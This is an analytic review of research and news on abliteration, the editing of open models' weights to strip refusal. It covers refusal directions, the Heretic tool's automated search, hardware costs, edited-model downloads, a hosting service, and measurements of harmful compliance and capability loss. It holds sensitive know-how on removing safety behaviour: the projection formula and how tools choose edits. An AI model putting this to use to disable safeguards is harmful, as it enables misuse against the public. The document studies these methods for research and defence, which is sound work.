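The usual difference in means mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by including harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two points in the input: the last token of the user's request, and the last token before the model's reply, after the markers that the chat software adds to end the user's turn. Arditi and colleagues had used the tokens after the request. At each point, Zhao and colleagues calculated the mean activation for refused harmful requests and the mean for answered harmless requests. They then checked which mean was closer to the activations from the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused.

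In the three models tested, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the end of the request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model refused. The models therefore seem to encode harmfulness first and refusal slightly later.

The two points also give two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, the team asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The right answer for a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer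 to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence because the model answered affirmatively, whereas a simple push towards refusal would have produced a "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence because "No" was already the correct answer, and a push towards refusal would also favour it. The test therefore can't show whether the model's assessment of the request stayed the same or the push hid a change.

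A fine-tuning experiment supports the separation more directly. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness scores barely moved. *Minionese* reports a similar gap without any change to the weights. In languages such as Hindi and Swahili, simple classifiers could still detect harmfulness in a model's activations under conditions where the model often complied.

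The separation is incomplete, however. When Zhao and colleagues used the internal score to classify harmful requests that the models had accepted, it identified 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Some persuasive rewordings also led the model to comply by changing its internal representation of a harmful request to that of a harmless one.

Abliteration can probably break the link between recognising harm and refusing while leaving much of the recognition intact. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks, steering and fine-tuning, but not permanently abliterated models. If it's right, teaching a model to recognise harm more accurately won't make its refusals much harder to remove, because the edit acts on a step after recognition.

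### What the usual comparison measures

The harmless half of a set of contrast prompts is usually everyday requests about things like cooking or travel, while the harmful half is about hacking, drugs and violence. The difference between the two halves' mean activations could therefore reflect the subject of the requests as well as harmfulness and refusal. The usual way to control for this is to match the subjects, for example by comparing requests to break into a network with questions about how to defend one.

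Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, computed refusal directions for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model by comparing harmful prompts in nine categories with harmless prompts written to match each one. He expected this to give a purer refusal signal, but edits using these directions barely reduced refusal. The unedited model refused all ten test requests, and it still refused at least nine after every edit based on matched prompts. Edits based on unmatched prompts reduced refusals to zero.

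According to Petrov, subtracting prompts on the same subject cancels most of the difference between them and leaves a refusal component too small to have an effect. The difference between prompts on different subjects is about ten times larger because it includes the subject. On this account, the subject component does not affect refusal itself but makes the whole vector large enough to work.

This is hard to reconcile with the standard edit, which divides the difference by its length before using it. Suppose the subject contributes 3 and refusal contributes 1, along separate axes. The unmatched difference is (3, 1), which becomes roughly (0.95, 0.32) after division. The matched difference is (0, 1), which already has length one and points entirely along refusal. If subject and refusal added up like this, the matched direction should have worked at least as well as the unmatched one.

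Two other explanations seem possible. Accidental features of the prompts can more easily swamp a small difference, so the matched direction may have been a poor estimate. Or harmless questions about hacking may already produce some of the signal that leads to refusal, so subtracting them would remove part of that signal. Petrov's experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, and he acknowledges that it covers only one architecture and one set of prompts. Three quarters of the model's layers also use a different form of attention from the models in earlier abliteration research.

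Petrov also compared the directions with the activation differences between 18 pairs of prompts, each pair containing one refused and one answered prompt on the same subject. A version of the matched directions captured 60% of the difference on average, against 69% for the unmatched ones. That gap is fairly small, yet the two sets differed completely in their effect. This result and Gemma's ten ineffective directions are reasons not to predict what an edit will do from how closely its direction resembles refusal.

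The usual comparison measures a mixture, so it can find a direction that controls refusal without showing which part of the mixture is responsible. This model lost all ten refusals under the unmatched comparison, so the failure of the matched one doesn't suggest that its refusals were durable.

### More directions, more durable?

Young points out that an edit may not have to remove several directions even if a model represents refusal in several dimensions. He cites a study of Llama-3-8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller perpendicular ones, such as a direction for role-play, only modified it. In a model like that, the smaller directions would do little to preserve refusal once the dominant one was removed.

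It is just as risky to conclude from a failed edit, such as the one on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, that newer training has spread refusal over more dimensions. Young lists other possible causes. Changes in a model's architecture can let part of a removed signal back into the residual stream. Later layers can partly compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. The prompts may also have given a poor estimate of the direction. Young did not measure self-repair in the models he edited, so it remains a possible explanation.

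The success of a particular editing method also doesn't show whether refusal is one direction or several. The methods Young compared differ in their assumptions about where refusal lies, but also in how much of each weight matrix they change, what they optimise and how they search. A more direct test of refusal's durability would be to remove a model's main refusal signal and see whether the remaining signals still make it decline harmful requests.

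## What the automated tools do and what they need

Newer tools try many edits, measure each one's effect on the model, and keep the ones that score best, so a person can remove refusal without knowing how many directions refusal occupies.

### From choosing an edit to searching for one

The projection leaves several choices to whoever applies it. Each layer gives its own difference in means, so the person has to pick a direction, decide which layers to change, and decide how strongly to change them. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, writes the edit with a strength, $\alpha$:

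$$W' = W - \alpha\, r\,(r^{\top} W)$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the full projection. When it is 0.5, a matrix that wrote 2 units along $r$ before the edit now writes 1. A weak edit may leave the refusals in place, and a strong one in the wrong layers may damage the model's other abilities.

Earlier users made many of these choices by hand, using software to explore the directions at different layers. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told the US public broadcaster NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab. That slightly exaggerates the old difficulty. Lermen and colleagues removed refusal by fine-tuning for under $200 in 2023, though they were researchers who knew how to run the training.

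Heretic, a free tool that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2025, automatically chooses the direction, layers and strength for the edit. Its project page advertises "fully automatic censorship removal", as *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) notes. The program tries one combination, scores the edited model, and uses the scores so far to pick the next combination. The user only has to type two lines of instructions, according to NPR.

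The score combines two measurements. One is the number of harmful test requests that the edited model still refuses. The other is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model gives to each possible next token, $P$, with those of the edited model, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Suppose the original model gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the edited model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the KL divergence is about 0.03. If it gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.33. Identical probabilities give zero. Young measured the divergence on the first token of the replies to 100 harmless prompts, and treated values below 0.1 as excellent and values above 1 as a significant change.

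The search needs both measurements because an unedited model would have the best possible KL divergence, zero, and a model reduced to gibberish would have the fewest refusals. Suppose the search produces three candidates. The first leaves 40 refusals out of 100 with a divergence of 0.05, the second leaves 10 with a divergence of 0.2, and the third leaves 12 with a divergence of 0.5. The third is worse than the second on both measures, so it can be ruled out. The choice between the other two depends on how much change to the model the user will accept for fewer refusals. Both measures are rough proxies, since the refusal count is based on stock phrases and the divergence on a single token per reply.

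Sometimes the search finds no good compromise. In Young's comparison, Heretic's edit of a 12-billion-parameter StableLM model left 54 refusals out of 100, with a divergence of 1.6.

Searching saves the user effort but takes more computing time. Heretic took 33 to 109 minutes for each of the eight models that Young timed, while tools that calculate a direction and apply it once took roughly 2 to 20 minutes. Most of the difference probably comes from testing the candidate edits. Young let Heretic try 50 edits per model, so if it tested each one with 100 harmful requests, it had to generate 5,000 replies per model. Heretic worked on all 16 models Young tried, including one that isn't a transformer. FailSpy's abliterator, an older tool, worked on only five because it depends on a software library that supports a limited range of models.

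A second toolkit, OBLITERATUS, also configures the edit automatically. It has 15 modules for analysing a model and can either change the weights permanently or steer the model reversibly while it runs. This makes it useful for studying refusal as well as removing it.

### Requests without answers

Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, a paper from Alice, says that abliteration requires "no labeled data". The procedure Orr describes needs no labelled answers, but it begins by running harmful and harmless prompts through the model, and somebody must first have sorted them. That sorting is a form of labelling, though it takes little effort.

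The tools usually need a few hundred prompts. Young reports that FailSpy's abliterator uses about 256 harmful and 256 harmless ones. A search also needs prompts for scoring its candidates, and Young's final measurements used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Users don't have to write the prompts themselves, because public collections exist, and a tool that needs only two lines of instructions evidently doesn't need users to supply prompts.

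A few hundred contrast prompts is a lot compared with fine-tuning. Orr cites work by Qi and colleagues, who overrode safety training with as few as 10 examples. But a contrast prompt is only a request, while each fine-tuning example also needs an answer. If that answer is harmful, someone has to write it or find another model that will.

The choice of prompts still matters. Petrov's edits removed every refusal with one set of harmless prompts and almost none with another. If a tool comes with prompts its developer has tested, users don't have to make a choice that could easily ruin the edit. Someone editing an unusual model, or one that refuses in an unusual way, may have to choose new prompts.

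Every tool also needs the weights, because it has to run the model, read its activations and save a changed copy. "Without training data" is a fair description only if it means without fine-tuning and without harmful answers, since the edit still needs some data.

### Memory

Whether a home computer can abliterate a model depends mostly on the model's size. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB and 32 billion take up 64 GB. Besides the weights, the software needs memory for the activations and the text it is processing.

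| Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | Weights at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 700 billion | 1,400 GB | 350 GB |

Orr's hardware for running edited models fits this arithmetic. The models with 8 billion parameters ran on graphics processors with 24 GB of memory, the one with 12 billion on a processor with 40 GB, and those with 24 and 30 billion on processors with 80 GB. The largest, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, runs faster because it uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token, but all 30 billion still have to be in memory.

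The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of quantization, rounding the parameters so that each takes up less space. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss in a compressed form, which is why the smaller model can run on many laptops. Young describes an abliteration tool called DECCP that needs less than 8 GB of graphics memory because it works on a model in compressed pieces. Tools that work at full precision need 16 to 24 GB. DECCP can work in pieces because the edit treats each weight matrix separately. A search benefits less from working in pieces because it has to run the whole edited model to score each candidate.

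Schwartz, who heads a company that sells AI security, also told NPR that anyone with internet access and a laptop "for like 400 bucks" can now run such a tool. He gave no measurements. A laptop at that price rarely has more than 16 GB of memory, and the weights of an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model would fill all of that. It could perhaps handle a smaller or compressed model, though slowly without a good graphics processor. A more realistic minimum for editing an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model is a gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card. A 32-billion-parameter model needs compression or a much more expensive machine.

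The largest open models are too large for home computers. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has a 700-billion-parameter base, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, its weights would need 18 of the 80 GB processors that Young used. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a figure of 306 GB at one byte per parameter. That can't be right for a model of this size, which would need about 700 GB. The figure may belong to a lighter version called GLM-5.3-Flash.

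Anthropic abliterated both versions to study their hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware, editing the Flash version took 2,200 hours of graphics-processor time, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Eight processors would take about eleven and a half days to do this. The cost is more than twenty times what Lermen and colleagues spent fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, so abliteration is not always the cheaper method, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

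Someone who wants harmful answers from GLM-5.3 may not need to edit it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

Tom's Hardware argues that cost may be the biggest obstacle for would-be attackers. This is convincing for one person at home, but $4,400 is a small expense for a company or a criminal group, and only one of them has to pay it because it can share the edited file with the others. The cost of running the model is harder to avoid, because everyone who downloads the file needs suitable hardware. Tom's Hardware puts the rent for eight suitable processors at about $30 an hour.

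### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* used Heretic to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes "without any specialist hardware", according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the newspaper's report. The edited model then answered questions that the original had refused. In wider tests with Alice, modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

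The report omits the machine and the size of the model, so we can't tell from it what hardware the edit needs. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters would fit on a good gaming computer. One with 70 billion would need 140 GB of graphics memory at two bytes per parameter, or 35 GB after heavy compression, and few people would call a computer with either amount ordinary.

The time is also surprising, because Heretic took 33 minutes to edit Llama 3.1 8B in Young's comparison, on a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. The newspaper may have used a faster version of the tool, tried fewer candidate edits, or started from a compressed model. Orr reports a similar speed, editing six models of 8 to 30 billion parameters in under an hour in total on "a single consumer machine", but doesn't name the machine either. The two reports aren't fully independent, because Orr's paper comes from Alice,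 which also took part in the newspaper's tests.

These details tend to change when people repeat them. A client alert from the law firm Akerman says the investigation demonstrated that Heretic can strip all safety protections from models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and others in under ten minutes "using only a standard laptop". The newspaper's report doesn't mention a laptop and gives the ten-minute figure for only one model.

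In the test, a newspaper used a public tool to produce an edited model that answered questions the original refused. This supports the claim that the edit no longer requires a specialist, but it is weaker evidence about what hardware the edit needs. The test doesn't show that the answers were accurate, or that the same edit would work as quickly on every open model.

The Irish Times reports that Weidmann said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, but it doesn't give the model's size or the number of refusals that remained. The difference-in-means edit in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* failed on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. A search could well succeed where a fixed recipe fails, but Weidmann's remark alone doesn't show that it did here.

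### Models and downloads

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models outnumbered models on the site with guardrails removed by other methods.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
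| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 | Not given |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 | 13 million |
| Orr | March 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated" on Hugging Face | Over 4,800 | Over 3.5 million |

The two download figures are hard to reconcile. Weidmann counts fewer models than Orr but almost four times as many downloads, or about 3,700 per model against about 730. The two months between the counts could explain some of the gap. The tags could also explain some of it, because Weidmann calls Heretic's models "decensored", and a search for "abliterated" may miss many of them.

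Both sources have an interest in the subject. Alice sells protection against misuse of AI and might be expected to favour a high number, while Weidmann's figure measures the popularity of his own tool. His 13 million has no published method, so it is best read as the developer's claim. Orr's 3.5 million is more cautious, even though it covers more models.

Neither number measures how many people use edited models. The model counts include repackaged copies, and one Hugging Face account had contributed 187 compressed versions by the time of Orr's paper. The download counts may include repeat downloads and automated systems. Orr lists an edited 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 among the most downloaded, with 398,000 downloads. Its weights take up 144 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it seems unlikely that anywhere near 398,000 people run it at home in that form.

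People who want an edited model usually don't need to make one. They can look for a ready-made copy, and then they only need a computer that can run it.

### Edited models as a service

In September 2026, news outlets reported on Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that removes that requirement too by running edited models on its own servers and selling access to them. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company launched its latest model, an edited GLM-5.3, within weeks of the original's release. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* says customers can type questions into a web browser or connect their own software through an API, which lets programs exchange requests and answers.

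Such a customer doesn't need contrast prompts, the weights, an editing tool or a graphics processor, because the company has done the edit once and pays for the hardware. This matters most for large models. Someone with an old laptop could already run a small edited model, perhaps badly, but had no practical way to run one with 700 billion parameters.

Running a model is also cheaper per token when many users share the processors. Tom's Hardware estimates that generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 on rented processors would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, assuming the processors generate only 100 tokens per second. Servers normally handle many requests at once, so a company with enough customers can spread the rent over far more text than one user would generate.

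The company Abliteration markets the model for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents, and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. SC Media reports that one of the company's founders told TechCrunch the aim is to let defenders move quickly by modelling what attackers do. The company also says the edit leaves the model's reasoning and coding unchanged. Gizmodo takes this claim from the company's website, and it would need independent testing.

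A company that runs the model can still control how people use it, unlike someone who publishes a file. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models still refuse to write about two subjects, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The company also offers a moderation layer, but customers use it to set their own limits. When SC Media described the service, the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

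## What the edit removes, leaves and damages

An edited model asked how to pick a lock might still refuse. It might also lecture on burglary law, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help, or give confident instructions, which may or may not work. The edit may also have made the model worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. An evaluation therefore has four things to measure: how often the model refuses, how often it gives harmful answers, how often its answers are correct and useful, and how much of its general ability remains. Heretic's refusal count covers the first, and its KL divergence is a rough guide to the last.

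### Counting refusals

A keyword count takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. But the phrases it searches for can include words such as "illegal", so it may count an answer with a legal warning as a refusal.

Young's 2025 comparison of abliteration tools includes a check on 900 replies from six edited models. A keyword search flagged about 250 of the replies as refusals. A classifier that separates refusals from disclaimers flagged about 39, and only 28 replies were flagged by both methods. Young then dropped general words such as "illegal" and "unethical" from the keyword list. The keyword total fell to about 29, much closer to the classifier's, but both methods now flagged only 11 of the same replies. A keyword count can therefore be close to the correct total even when most of the replies it flags are not refusals.

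Keyword matching also misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples from Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the state's account. A keyword count would score all of these as answers.

A judge model, which reads the whole reply, should catch more of these cases. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three authors labelled replies to 450 prompts by hand. The judge model WildGuard agreed with their consensus on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching on 90.0%. Young's 2026 study, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a less favourable comparison with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). WildGuard scored 0.61 and keyword matching 0.37.

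The judge also has to suit what is being measured. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) counts refusals of harmless requests in two ways, by matching keywords and with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard usually counted fewer refusals than keyword matching on fine-tuned Gemma models, but it counted more on the base model (3.2% against 0.4%), probably because base models don't reliably use the stock phrases that the keywords match.

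Editing a model seems to make the disagreement worse. In Young's 2026 study, agreement between keywords and WildGuard (kappa) was 0.73 for the original models and 0.40 for the main group of edited ones. Over the first 100 tokens of each reply, the only part that Heretic's search uses, the two methods gave almost the same average refusal rate for the edited models. But their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 percentage points, and either method could give the higher rate. Over replies of up to 512 tokens, the keyword rate was 8.4 points higher, mainly because disclaimers tend to come late in a long answer. Young had no human labels for the edited models' replies, so he could not tell which method was right.

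### Five pairs of models

Young tested a claim by Weidmann, Heretic's developer, that edits based on a refusal direction increasingly fail on the newest models. He used five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer one. One pair came from each of Google's Gemma, Mistral's Mistral Small and the Allen Institute's OLMo, and two came from Alibaba's Qwen. One Qwen pair had models of 7 and 4 billion parameters, and the models in the other four pairs had 22 to 32 billion each.

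Young edited every model with several direction-based methods and with Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), the optimisation-based method that does not look for a direction. Each search was limited to 100 candidate edits. He kept the candidate with the fewest keyword refusals on a set of development prompts, considering only those with a KL divergence of at most 0.1. He then tested that edit on 972 harmful prompts. Of these, 44 turned out to match prompts in the search data, and the rest had played no part in the search. Four public benchmarks supplied 772 of the prompts, and the other 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection Young had helped compile.

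The newer models in the four larger pairs were not consistently harder to edit. In each pair, at least one method left the newer model with no more refusal than the older one. The newer models kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones after direction-based edits, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after ARA.

Part of the variation existed before the edits. In three of the pairs, the newer unedited model refused 13 to 18 percentage points more of the prompts than its predecessor. For example, the newer Mistral model refused 73.6% and the older one 55.7%. After direction-based edits, the two refused at about the same rate.

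The choice of test prompts could also reverse a result. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on the 200 malicious-code prompts, but 6.8 points less on the 772 public ones. Weighting each difference by its number of prompts gives the overall figure:

$$\frac{200 \times 49.3 + 772 \times (-6.8)}{972} \approx 4.7$$

An auditor would have judged the newer Gemma slightly easier to edit if they had tested it with only the public prompts, but far harder if they had used only the code prompts.

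Architecture explains some of the rest. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, which reintroduces part of a removed direction. When Young corrected one method for this, refusal fell by a further 3 to 20 points on the four affected models. The correction did little to narrow the gap between the two OLMo models, though, so the rescaling cannot be the main reason for that gap.

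The failed edit mentioned earlier, which left refusal slightly above its original level, was also on the newer Gemma model. In that search, every candidate with a KL divergence of up to 3, thirty times the cap, left refusals on the development prompts at 98% or higher. A different method removed nearly all of the same model's refusals within the cap, so the failure does not show that the model resists abliteration. Other researchers have attributed similar failures on an earlier Gemma model to a few very large activation values that distort the estimated direction, but Young did not test that explanation.

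*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied one direction-based procedure to 24 models from ten developers. According to Young's summary of the results, susceptibility varied between models and did not follow size. The best predictors were the method of safety training and the architecture. The same team reports removing the Chinese model Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests while preserving its other refusals. An "abliterated" model may therefore still refuse requests on some subjects.

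### How much one search can tell

Heretic's search starts from random candidates, so its results depend partly on chance. To measure this effect, Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed. Refusal changed in all ten, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. After ARA, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one with the first seed, but the same amount with the second.

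From these repeats Young estimated a standard deviation, $\sigma$, of 9.15 points for one search. A comparison between two models involves two searches, so its standard deviation is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. He treated a difference as larger than search noise only if it exceeded twice that amount:

$$2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 9.15 \approx 25.9 \text{ points}$$

Only five of the 16 comparisons among the larger models passed. Just one, from the OLMo pair, passes if we instead assume, plausibly, that results vary less when refusal is near 0% or 100%. The evidence that newer OLMo models resist direction-based edits is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence about the other families is weak. Even these conclusions depend on applying an estimate of run-to-run variation from 4- and 7-billion-parameter models to much larger ones, because Young ran each of the main searches only once.

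The developer of the OLMo models also made WildGuard, the judge used for the OLMo result, and trained the models on about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's data. WildGuard might therefore label these models' responses differently from those of other models. This is less of a worry because a second judge, from Alibaba, gave a gap of 32.3 points, compared with 36.9 from WildGuard.

Young's refusal rates are best read as upper limits on the refusal that a determined editor would have to accept. They are what remained after 100 tries under a strict cap on KL divergence, and more tries or a looser cap could lower them. Young also tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than his best edit of the same original. The rate was 1.4% against his 14.0% on one of the newer models and 0.7% against 10.8% on another, with average benchmark scores within a point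 of the originals.

The study is a preprint, and Young added several of its analyses after seeing the main results. He gave each model one attempt per prompt and turned off reasoning in the models that have it. With reasoning on, those models might refuse more or less often than they did in these tests.

### From unrefused to harmful

Across the 32 edited models in the four larger pairs, WildGuard labelled an average of 32.3% of replies as refusals. For 972 prompts, that leaves

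$$972 \times (1 - 0.323) \approx 658$$

replies that weren't refusals. The HarmBench judge labelled 75.1% of the unrefused replies as harmful:

$$658 \times 0.751 \approx 494$$

On average, an edited model refused about a third of the prompts and gave harmful answers to about half. The judges considered the remaining 164 or so replies neither refusals nor harmful, though some were presumably evasive or confused. Before editing, the models refused about 80% of the prompts on average, leaving around 190 that they did not refuse. The edits more than tripled the number of prompts that were not refused.

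These are averages over edits that ranged from near-complete removal to outright failure, so they may not describe any single model. The judges also saw only the start of many answers, because about two thirds of the unrefused replies, counting the small pair, were cut off at the 512-token limit. A judge may label a reply harmful because it opens like a set of instructions, even if it was cut off before providing anything useful.

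### Compliance without competence

The HarmBench judge cannot establish whether a procedure would work, and this problem is older than the tools. Souly, Lu and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), and their scores were usually well below those reported by the jailbreaks' inventors. They traced the gap partly to earlier automatic evaluators, which gave high scores to models that did not refuse but could not give useful answers.

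Measuring usefulness directly is awkward, because a researcher would need the correct answers to dangerous questions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues got round this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbreaking them. They define the tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

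$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

The accuracy after the jailbreak counts only questions the model agreed to answer. If a model solves 80% of problems without the refusal training and, once jailbroken, 60% of those it attempts, the tax is 0.25. The worst jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy by 92%. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the tax shrinks considerably as models become more capable. Both papers study jailbreak prompts, which can clutter or disguise a request. An edited model receives the plain request, so its losses need to be measured separately.

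For abliteration, Young cites *Ablating Safety* (Isaac David and Arthur Gervais, 2026), which found that removing a single refusal direction raised the models' score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The figures are correct, but the experiment was small. It used three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and removed the direction by steering, not by editing the weights. The security score came from 30 legitimate tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. Unsafe compliance was measured with ten requests for misuse, so across the three models it rose from three of 30 replies to 14.

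The models refused only 17% of the security tasks before the edit, so removing the refusal direction could unlock little. Refusals fell to 11%, but removing a random direction lowered them by the same amount, so the drop wasn't specific to the refusal direction. The gain in the security score isn't stable either. In a pilot with fewer prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the scores of all three models, from 0.61 to 0.53 in the largest.

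The rise in unsafe compliance is better supported, since removing a random direction left it at 0.10. But the rule-based scorer checked only whether replies avoided refusing and used the language of step-by-step procedures, not whether the steps were right. The experiment supports the narrow conclusion that a model can become much more willing to help with misuse while hardly improving at related legitimate work. These small models mostly lacked training in the tasks. When David and Gervais instead fine-tuned them on 240 security examples, their score on legitimate work rose to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13.

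Carleo, Liguori and colleagues found the same division in models that write code. For *Willing but Unable* (2026), they abliterated models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and asked them to insert security flaws into working programs. Refusals fell to zero or close to it. The share of the 14-billion-parameter model's replies that contained valid code rose from 0% to at least 95%, but this wasn't a gain in ability, because the original model had refused every request and so produced no code. According to Young's summary, how often the edited models succeeded in inserting a flaw depended on their size. Larger models can do more of what they agree to do, so removing refusal from a capable model is more dangerous than removing it from a weak one.

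The edit doesn't reliably help defenders either. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) compares original and edited versions of the same models on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Both versions usually answered, but the originals were often better at simple diagnosis when the request used neutral wording. The edited models became more competitive when the request was openly about security or the task required working through code. A security team that switched to an abliterated model could therefore get worse results on some tasks and better results on others.

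### General ability

The 2024 capability checks found almost no loss on standard benchmarks. Young's December 2025 comparison is less reassuring. He checked whether four tools would run on sixteen models, but compared benchmark scores before and after editing for only three models.

Scores for general knowledge and common sense changed little. The largest losses were on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where changes ranged from a gain of 1.51 points, which is within the margin of error, to a loss of 18.81, which is far outside it. Both extremes came from the same model, the 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5, edited with different tools. Young suggests that arithmetic is sensitive because one small error early in a calculation makes the final answer wrong, and that refusal and mathematical reasoning may rely on some of the same parts of the model.

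The shared-machinery explanation is hard to assess. One tool damaged Yi's arithmetic and two others didn't, which suggests that removing refusal need not cause the damage. But Young did not report how much refusal the other two tools left behind, and they may have avoided the damage by removing less of it. He also ran each tool once with its default settings, so the results reflect those settings as well as the methods.

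The comparison also gives an early warning about KL divergence. These are the three models for which Young reported both the divergence and the arithmetic scores after Heretic's edit:

| Edited model | KL divergence | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | 44.58% | 40.11% | −4.47 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.248 | 70.89% | 52.08% | −18.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | 48.52% | 48.37% | −0.15 |

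The model with the highest divergence lost almost nothing, while the one with the lowest lost more than four points. The divergence covers only the first token of each reply, but an edited model can begin its solution to a word problem with the same word as the original and still make a mistake in the third line.

Young's 2026 study confirmed this on a larger scale. Across 56 edited models, changes in capability had essentially no correlation with first-token KL divergence, but they did correlate with a measure that covers whole answers. To compute this measure, Young fed each edited model the original model's replies to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much the log-probability of each token fell. The average drop ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 in his main set of 42 edited models. At the upper end, the edited model gave each token about 76% of its original probability on average ($e^{-0.279}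 \approx 0.76$).

In those 42 models, the average change across five benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and coding ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, and most of the changes were small enough to be noise. These averages can hide larger losses on a single benchmark. One edited model fell by 13.2 points on a coding test, which alone lowers a five-test average by only 2.6. The correction for Gemma's and OLMo's architecture did much more damage. With it, the newer Gemma model lost 53 points on one coding benchmark and 21.4 on average, although the edit stayed under the cap on KL divergence that was supposed to prevent such losses.

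Many of Young's harmless test prompts sound dangerous. In the 2026 results, 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer of the harmless prompts than their originals did, which is an improvement for ordinary users. The exception was the failed Gemma edit.

Other changes would not appear in a benchmark score. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), Fafuła gave original and edited models from two families a decision task that contained nothing to refuse. The originals never declined in 10,800 decisions. The edited models were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, whereas one would expect it to move the same way in both if the edit had only freed the models to speak more openly. The same publisher had edited both families with the same method, so Fafuła attributes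 the difference to the original models. He had predicted only the optimism, and the other effects still need to be replicated. They matter to anyone who uses an edited model for advice and assumes that it differs from the original only in what it will discuss.

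## Whether refusal can be made to survive editing

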